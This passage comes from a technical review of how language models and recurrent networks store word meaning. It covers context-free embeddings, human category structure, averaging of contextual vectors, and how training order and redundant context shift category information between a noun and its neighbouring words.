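Because the prompt is the same for every word, it must help by changing how the model processes the word, perhaps by making the input more like the training text. Voyage-3 evidently had information about these words that testing them alone would have missed completely. The table overstates the gain somewhat, because Ranjan chose the best of four prompts on the test itself. Some prompts made some models worse, as when putting "the word" in front lowered text-embedding-3-large from .57 to .49.

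A space before a word changes its vector because many models have separate vocabulary items for *dog* at the start of a text and *dog* after a space, which is the usual form in running text. A lone noun without the space may therefore have different input weights from the same noun in a sentence, or break into different pieces.

Splitting a word into pieces does not always harm its vector. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) found that BERT's similarity estimates tended to be more accurate for words its vocabulary split into many pieces than for words it split into few. Language models can reassemble the pieces to some extent. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found three attention heads in an early layer that push the state slightly towards a split word's "canonical embedding", the input vector for the whole word. The average cosine with that vector was only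 .053, but the strength of the push predicted moderately well whether the model would recover the word (rank correlation .52).

When a word at the start of a text is split into pieces, averaging the pieces' states is risky. If the first piece has massive activations, it will dominate the mean, and the state of the last piece is probably a better choice.

### Human categories in context-free vectors

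The input weights of large models contain a good deal of category information. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s and clustered the items' vectors in more than 40 language models. They scored the clusters with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement with the human categories and 1 for a perfect match.

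The input vectors averaged about .45 and the best later layers about .55. Shani and colleagues used fixed prompts for the later layers, so the gain did not come from sentences typical of each noun. Some of it must come from choosing the best of many layers on the same items. The highest score they highlight, .60, belongs to BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of much larger models. Model size evidently matters little for this test, although the study could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

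In OLMo-7B, agreement with the human categories reached about 80% of its final level in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. After that, agreement improved slowly, and the clearest categories shifted from the 29th layer to the 23rd.

People also regard some members of a category as better examples than others. They see a robin, for instance, as a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues tested whether models reflect this by correlating human typicality ratings with the cosine between the vectors for each item and its category name, such as *robin* and *bird*. The correlation was .38 for BERT's input vectors but below .15 for most models that predict the next word. It was generally even weaker in the layers with the clearest categories. They conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure.

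The cosine may be a poor test of this, because a category name has its own pattern of use. People say *bird feeder* and *bird flu*, but not *robin feeder* or *robin flu*. So *robin* and *penguin* could both be far from *bird*, even if *robin* were closer to the centre of the bird words. Comparing each item with the average vector of the category's members would avoid this problem.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. They score a set of clusters by

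$$\mathcal{L} = I(X; C) + \beta D$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that the cluster reveals about an item's identity, $D$ is the average squared distance from an item's vector to its cluster's centre, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Lower is better, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. But the clusters came from k-means, an algorithm that minimises $D$. If $D$ for the human categories also uses the model's vectors, they are at a disadvantage from the start. The comparison would come out this way even if people's own mental representations were just as compact, so it is weak evidence about how people organise concepts.

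The categories also have a hierarchy. In a 2025 account by Kiho Park and colleagues, making a concept more specific adds a direction at right angles to the broader concept:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

A model could then make *mammal* more likely relative to other animals without changing how strongly it represents *animal*. Nava and Wyart derived the hierarchy from word co-occurrence. They accept that it is real but argue that it does not require exact right angles. Near-right angles are weak evidence anyway, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

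### A word's meaning or a summary of its sentences

Vulić and colleagues treat averaging as a way to recover word knowledge already in the model. Bommasani and colleagues, more cautiously, write that it is unclear what information averaging loses, and they leave open whether the averaged vectors reliably represent the original model.

That averaged vectors score well cannot settle this. *Aligned at the Start* (2024), which looks for conceptual groupings in the input vectors of language models, describes a 2021 method that averages BERT's states at positions where a mask hides the word. These states are computed from the surrounding words alone, yet on standard tests their averages contained richer semantic information than Word2Vec or GloVe. So a vector can describe a word very well even if it only summarizes the sentences the word appears in. Ranjan's prompts are the opposite case, since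 they give every word the same context and the vectors still do well.

The two kinds of vector can agree because training builds a word's weights from the sentences in which it occurs. They come apart when the sampled sentences differ from the training text, or when a word has several uses, like *june*. The breakdown by Houghton and colleagues makes the second case exact. Suppose a share $p$ of the sampled sentences use *walk* as a noun and the rest use it as a verb. Its average is then

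$$\bar{v} = \mu + \alpha + (2p - 1)(\beta_{\text{noun}} + \gamma_{\text{noun}})$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha$ belongs to *walk* in both uses, $\beta_{\text{noun}}$ to nouns in general and $\gamma_{\text{noun}}$ to *walk* as a noun. The verb terms do not appear because they are the negatives of the noun terms. If 90% of the sentences use the noun, 80% of the noun part remains. With equal numbers it vanishes, although the model's knowledge of *walk* is the same.

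The part of a word's vector that varies with context contains information a model could use. Houghton and colleagues took the last layer's states, removed the direction that nouns share, and trained classifiers to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses. In the two largest models, the classifiers were right 90% and 94% of the time, where chance was 50%. Averaging a word's vectors over equal numbers of noun and verb uses discards this distinction.

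One response is to choose the sentences deliberately, as *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020) does. The choice is then part of how the vector is defined, and someone interested in what a dog looks like might choose different sentences from someone interested in what dogs do.

There may be no single correct choice, because people's concepts also change with context. *LECAT* cites evidence that context makes some features of a concept more active than others. People may think of *round* whenever someone mentions a basketball, but perhaps think of *floats* only in a story about a shipwreck. An averaged vector would reflect *floats* in proportion to the number of shipwreck stories in the sample.

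An experimenter can measure how much the sample of sentences matters by averaging the states for *dog* over stories and, separately, over veterinary manuals, then doing the same for *cat*. If the story average for *dog* is closer to the manual average for *dog* than to the story average for *cat*, the word affects the average more than the choice of sentences does. If it is closer to the story average for *cat*, the average mostly reflects the stories.

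## Why category information moves into neighbouring words

A network can treat *dog* as an animal in every sentence even though the word's own weights contain little of that information. Huebner and Willits (2021) showed how this can happen with the sentence *the black dog jumps*. When the network predicts *jumps*, its state contains both *black* and *dog*. If *black* often comes before animals that jump, it already makes *jumps* more likely, so *dog* only has to supply the remaining information needed to predict it. They call such representations *entangled*, because information about a word's category is spread over the representations of its neighbours, unlike *atomic* representations, where the word's own weights contain all of it.

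A simple sum shows how training can produce either kind. Suppose the score for *jumps* is a contribution $a$ from *black* plus a contribution $d$ from *dog*, both start at 0, and the correct score is 1. After every *black dog jumps*, training changes both by the same amount:

$$\Delta a = \Delta d = \eta\,(1 - a - d)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The changes stop when the sum reaches 1.

| Training text | *black* | *dog* | Score after *black dog* | Score after *dog* alone |
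|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only *black dog jumps* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First *dog jumps*, then *black dog jumps* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second case, *dog* already gives the correct score when *black* first appears, so no error remains to change the weight of *black*. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a noise learns little about a light that later accompanies the noise. After *black dog*, both versions of the network predict *jumps* equally well, so the training loss does not favour either.

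### An artificial language with adjustable redundancy

To test this, Huebner and Willits generated 100,000 sequences of four words in the fixed order A X B Y, with 32 possible words in each position. They compare the X-words to nouns and the Y-words to verb phrases that suit those nouns. In *the doll over there looks funny*, for example, *doll* would be the X-word and *over there* the B-word. The X-words fell into four categories, and each X-word appeared only with Y-words of the matching category. The A-words were random.

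They varied how much the B-words revealed about the coming Y-word. At a setting of β = 0, a B-word was equally likely with every category, and at β = 1 it always matched the category of the X-word. At β = 0.5, it behaved in the first way half the time and in the second way the other half. One can measure the resulting redundancy in bits:

$$R = I(X;Y) - I(X;Y \mid B)$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is the information the X-word provides about the category of the Y-word, and $I(X;Y \mid B)$ is the information it adds once the B-word is known. With four equally common categories, the X-word alone provides 2 bits.

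Huebner and Willits trained ten SRNs with 64 hidden units at each setting and computed the balanced accuracy of the words' input weights:

| β | B-word matches the category | Redundancy | X-words | B-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% of the time | 0 bits | 100% | chance (50%) |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.45 bits | reached 100%, then slowly fell | rose above chance |
| 1 | 100% | 2 bits | about 80% | about 96% |

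At full redundancy, the X-words still predicted the Y-words perfectly, but the X-words' own weights no longer grouped perfectly by category. LSTMs gave similar results. Huebner and Willits had chosen the training settings that produced the best category scores, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the weaker grouping.

Their explanation is that the network relies on the B-word for part of what the X-word would otherwise contribute. But the network also has to predict the B-word, and at full redundancy it can only use the X-word to do so. If any B-word of the right category can follow, the X-words' states must still encode their category in some form, and a trained probe would probably find it even though the similarities score only 80%. If instead each X-word has its own B-word, X-words of the same category need different states to predict different B-words. That would lower their score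 even if no information moved to the B-words.

The paper's appendix reports a version of the experiment that largely avoids this problem, in which the redundant information was in the A-words, which come *before* the X-word. At full redundancy, neither the A-words nor the X-words alone captured the categories perfectly. But when Huebner and Willits gave the network both words and used the resulting hidden state, the category score was at ceiling. This is good evidence that the information was spread across the two words.

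In the same experiment, when redundancy was only partial, the X-words stayed at 100% and the A-words stayed close to chance. *Black* in *the black dog jumps* is an A-word, and adjectives in real speech are nearly always only partly redundant with the noun. The evidence for entanglement is therefore weaker for this introductory example than for words after the noun, as in *the dog in the house jumps*. But natural language has many overlapping clues, and several partly redundant words might together have the same effect as one fully redundant word.

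### Starting with less redundant input

In the next experiment, Huebner and Willits tested whether early training could protect the X-words. All the networks spent the second half of their training, 1,500 steps, on the fully redundant language. They differed only in the first 1,500 steps:

| β in the first half | X-words at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 78% |

After a first half without redundancy, the networks never learned the categories of the B-words, even though the B-words predicted the Y-words perfectly in the second half. The X-words already predicted the Y-words, so there was almost no error left for the B-words to reduce. The second row of the sum with *black* and *dog* shows the same pattern.

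The X-words fell from 100% to 88% even though their relation to the Y-words had not changed, so their fall needs another explanation. It may have happened because the X-words were now also needed to predict the B-words. When the redundancy was in the A-words instead, networks that began with no redundancy or partial redundancy kept their nearly perfect scores throughout the second half. Only the A-words had changed in that version, so the X-words probably had nothing new to predict.

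The experiment shows that the order of the input can determine where a network stores information, even when every network finishes training on the same text. Training stopped after the second 1,500 steps, so the protection may fade with longer training.

### Two tests on speech to children

Natural speech offers many redundant clues to a noun's category. For example, a cat may be described as *mean*, as having *jumped*, and as the one *that bit the dog*. Huebner and Willits used a measure of the same kind as $R$ to check that the contexts of nouns in CHILDES overlap in this way. They then trained SRNs with 512 hidden units on about 5 million words from the corpus and scored the input weights of the 720 probe words from their 2018 study.

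In Experiment 3a, the researchers first trained ten networks on pairs consisting of a probe word and a nonsense word that identified its category. After 37,000 steps, the category score was perfect. They then moved the probe words' weights into new networks that were otherwise random, and trained the new networks on speech to children for about 3 million steps. The score declined slowly but ended well above that of ordinary networks. This shows that atomic representations can survive a long period of ordinary training, but not that a network could acquire them from speech, because the nonsense words had supplied the categories.

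Experiment 3b removed that advantage. Huebner and Willits trained the networks on speech to children for 1 million steps, then reset every weight except the input weights of the probe words to a random value. They then trained the networks for another 2 million steps. Ten other networks continued training without a reset.

The sum with *black* and *dog* suggests why this might help. Suppose training has given each word a contribution of 0.5, and a reset returns *black* to 0. The total is now 0.5 too low, so further training adds 0.25 to each word, leaving *dog* at 0.75 and *black* at 0.25. A second reset of *black*, followed by more training, would raise *dog* to 0.875.

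The paper reports its outcome inconsistently. It describes the plotted curves as showing the reset networks first dropping below the others and finally surpassing them, and its abstract and discussion also report an improvement. But the final scores it gives are 65.71% for the reset networks and 66.29% for the others, each with a margin of error of 0.17 points. If these numbers are right, the reset hurt performance. The scale of the plot is consistent with either order. The two numbers were most likely swapped.

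Even then, the gain is only 0.58 points, and it may have another cause. A reset does more than remove the links between nouns and their neighbours. It could, for example, move a network out of a poor arrangement of its recurrent weights. A useful control would reset the probe words too, or keep the weights of some other set of words instead.

The treatments made no significant difference to next-word prediction in either experiment. Perplexity on unseen speech was about 69 to 70 in every group. In Experiment 3a, networks with very different category scores for single words predicted equally well, so prediction error alone gives little indication of how atomic a network is.

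### What entanglement predicts for a word read alone

An SRN's state for a lone word is little more than the word's input weights. Entanglement should therefore lower the category score for lone words but leave the score in ordinary sentences mostly unchanged, because the neighbouring words there supply the missing category information. The 2018 experiment on training order showed this pattern. Age-ordered networks scored 68.1% on lone words and random-order networks scored 65.2%, but both groups did equally well with ordered context.

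Unfamiliar input can also lower lone-word scores, but the 2021 experiments avoid this problem by scoring the input weights directly. They show that the weights can lack category information, at least in an artificial language.

Shuffling the context lowered both groups' scores equally, which is harder to explain. If the random-order networks relied more on neighbouring words, one might expect shuffling to lower their scores more. Entanglement fits this result only if the neighbours contribute about as much in random order as in normal order. That is possible for a word like *furry*, which suggests an animal wherever it appears, but less likely for a word whose effect depends on its position.

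Two further tests would separate entanglement from other explanations. The first would score neighbouring words for category information, as Huebner and Willits did with the B-words. If entanglement is the explanation, adjectives and verbs such as *furry*, *ripe* and *barked* should contain more information about noun categories in the random-order networks than in the age-ordered ones. The second would pair a noun with an adjective that usually describes another category. After *the ripe dog*, an entangled network's state should move further towards the fruits than an atomic network's, because more of the category information comes from *ripe*.

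### Early speech as a good start

Entanglement may explain why age-ordered training improves lone-word scores. Speech to very young children consists of short utterances, which leave less room for redundant clues. In *doggie jumps*, only *doggie* can predict *jumps*. The network would then learn the categories of nouns early, leaving little error to assign to other words when longer sentences come later.

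Huebner's 2019 thesis compares several explanations and favours what he calls the *good-start hypothesis*. He tested two of its core assumptions in artificial languages and found strong support for both. His 2022 thesis develops the idea into *Semantic Property Inheritance* theory, or SPIN, which describes how the training text, the learning process and the training strategy together determine what a network stores with a word. Huebner considers it especially damaging when a word before the noun reliably predicts a word after it, because the network can then make the prediction without using the noun. SPIN predicts that nouns will be more atomic after age-ordered training than after training in the reverse order, and his simulations confirmed this.

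A comparison with reverse order cannot show whether a simple start helps or a simple ending hurts. The 2018 comparison with random order suggests that a simple start helps, but it used only one random order.

The sum with *black* and *dog* leaves a gap in the explanation, because it doesn't show why training order should matter. If a network trains on *black dog jumps* first, both words reach 0.5, and later training on *dog jumps* raises *dog* to 1, the same value it reaches when the short sentence comes first. Mixing the two sentences also gives this result after enough training, since only 0 for *black* and 1 for *dog* fit both sentences. For order to matter, something must prevent the later correction. Training may stop too soon, or the early weights may become hard to change, as the 2018 conference abstract proposed.

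Early speech also repeats many phrases, and some of this repetition may make it more redundant. In *Order matters*, Huebner and Willits found that up to about the age of two, children hear far fewer new six-word sequences than they would if the transcripts came in random order. Repeating a phrase such as *look at the* is harmless if it comes before every kind of noun, but *eat your* becomes a redundant clue if it comes only before food words. Testing the good-start hypothesis therefore requires measuring $R$ separately for early and late speech. Huebner compared the two kinds of speech in a 2019 thesis, but found inconsistent evidence for differences in semantic category structure.

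The effect of removing punctuation fits the hypothesis better. Without full stops, words from the previous utterance can act as redundant clues to the next, which may be why the advantage of age order disappeared.

The hypothesis also has to explain why age order did not improve syntactic categories in the 2020 study by Huebner and Willits. Neighbouring words are often better clues to a word's part of speech than to its meaning. *The*, for instance, strongly suggests that a noun will follow, but not whether it will be an animal or a fruit. If redundancy with neighbours were the whole explanation, age order should have helped with syntactic categories too. It may not have done so because the syntactic scores had little room to improve, or because *the* comes before so many different words that the network still needs the noun itself.

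### The dispute over starting small

The claim that networks learn better when they start with simple input goes back to Elman (1993), who called this "starting small". His SRN failed to learn an artificial language in which 75% of the sentences contained relative clauses, as in *boy who chases girls walks*. It succeeded when he raised the proportion in stages from zero, and also when he trained it on the full language but limited its memory at first and gradually extended it.

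Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to repeat the result with more realistic sentences. Their language had 26 words and rules about who can do what, for example that only dogs bark. They varied the share of relative clauses that obeyed these rules for the noun they described, from none to all. For each version, 20 networks received the full language from the start and 20 began with simple sentences. They then compared the networks' predictions with the true probabilities of each next word.

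In the main experiments, starting with simple sentences never improved predictions and made them worse overall. The disadvantage was larger when all the relative clauses obeyed the rules than when none had to. Training settings similar to Elman's did not restore the benefit. Rohde and Plaut averaged only the best 16 networks in each group of 20, which could hide a difference in how often the two methods failed completely. Still, their best networks learned the full language well without starting on simple sentences.

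They found one exception, in which the simple start reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.064. In this case, every sentence in the final language had a relative clause, and that clause gave no information about the main clause, not even whether the main clause's subject was singular or plural. They consider such a language unnatural, because the words between a noun and its verb are usually related to the noun.

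Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, reached the same conclusion in a longer study. They found that the networks needed neither simplified input nor limited memory, and that both did more harm as semantic rules made the languages more like English.

Rohde and Plaut scored predictions, while Huebner and Willits scored the vectors of single words, so these results contradict the good-start hypothesis less directly than they seem to. The sentences in the two studies are very similar, though. A noun, a relative clause and a verb correspond to X, B and Y, and a clause that always follows the rules resembles β = 1.

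In *dog who chases cats barks*, the network must retain information about *dog* until it reaches *barks*. Rohde and Plaut argue that related words in between make this easier, since the network can learn the short connections first and build the long one from them. In Huebner and Willits's account, the same related words carry some of the information that the noun would otherwise carry. Redundancy can therefore help a network predict the verb while leaving less category information in the noun. In the 2018 study, too, age order improved the vectors of nouns presented alone without improving prediction.

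Rohde and Plaut also warn that starting with simple sentences can produce inefficient representations, which the network must restructure when it is trained on harder ones. Under the good-start hypothesis, the early representations' resistance to change is the benefit, because it keeps category information with the noun. Whether this resistance is good or bad depends on what the network is for.

Experiments with people do not answer the question either. Poletiek, Conway and colleagues (2018), in *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?*, taught participants artificial languages with clauses inside other clauses. Participants learned better when the number of clauses grew gradually than when the examples came in random order. In a more complex language, they applied what they knew of simple structures to complex ones better when the examples grew more complex in structure, rather than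 only longer. In speech to children, length and structure increase together, so an effect of ordering it by the child's age could come from either. The experiments also tested grammar, so they do not show whether people store a noun's meaning more separately after a simple start.

Evidence from children's own speech is also indirect. Linke and Ramscar (2025), in *Sequence structure in children's speech reveals non-linear development*, trained separate sets of word vectors on the speech of children of different ages. They found that the relations between word categories reorganise as children get older, and suggest that not knowing the exact meaning of words can help with learning and communication. But these vectors are static, so they cannot show whether a child stores a category with the noun or with its neighbours.

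### Age order in transformers

Huebner and Willits suggest that entanglement may occur only in networks that process words strictly in order. They note that word vectors from transformers do well on several lexical tests, but averaged vectors can score well even if the word's own representation is not atomic. The sum with *black* and *dog* applies to any model that combines several words to make one prediction, whether or not it is recurrent, although attention could change how much each word contributes.

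Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of training order in a transformer. They divided the English part of CHILDES into five blocks by age and trained small GPT-2 models ten times on each block before moving to the next. They tested grammar by checking which of two similar sentences the model assigned a higher probability, and meaning by comparing the similarity of word vectors with human ratings.

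| Order of the blocks | Grammar (chance 50%) | Correlation with word similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Age order | 75.6% | .20 |
| Reverse order | 77.6% | .20 |
| Random order | 76.9% | .19 |

Training in age order gave no advantage on either test. The word similarity result is more relevant, but it is weak evidence against an effect on nouns. The correlations were so low that a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues also took the vectors from whichever hidden layer did best, and later layers might recover information missing from a word's input vector. They divided the data into only five blocks, compared with 256 in the SRN study. About 90% of the data came from conversations with children aged two to five, so it included little of the earliest speech. The same training method failed for RoBERTa, whose scores stayed close to chance.

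Most newer work orders text by something other than the child's age. Much of it belongs to the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes entrants who sorted text by sentence length or variety of vocabulary, and more recent ones who ordered it by the model's own responses. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) includes sequences that begin with speech to children and end with written English. The topic, style and speakers change together in such a sequence, so even a large effect would not show that less redundant early speech caused it.

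A related question is whether speech to children is better training text regardless of its order. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on CHILDES usually did worse on syntax than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Like Rohde and Plaut's results, this doesn't rule out atomic nouns, because a model could have them and still do poorly on syntax.

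Other languages could provide a sharper test. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) mentions a 2024 project that trained small language models on age-ordered speech to children in French, German, Japanese and Chinese. In Japanese, relative clauses come before the noun, so they occupy the position of A-words, not B-words. Partial redundancy in that position did not harm the X-words. If the artificial language is a good guide, relative clauses should take less category information from Japanese nouns than from English ones.

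None of these newer studies appears to report how age order affects the semantic categories of single nouns in a transformer. A straightforward way to test whether the effect depends on recurrence would be to score a transformer's input vectors after age-ordered, reverse-order and several random-order training runs.
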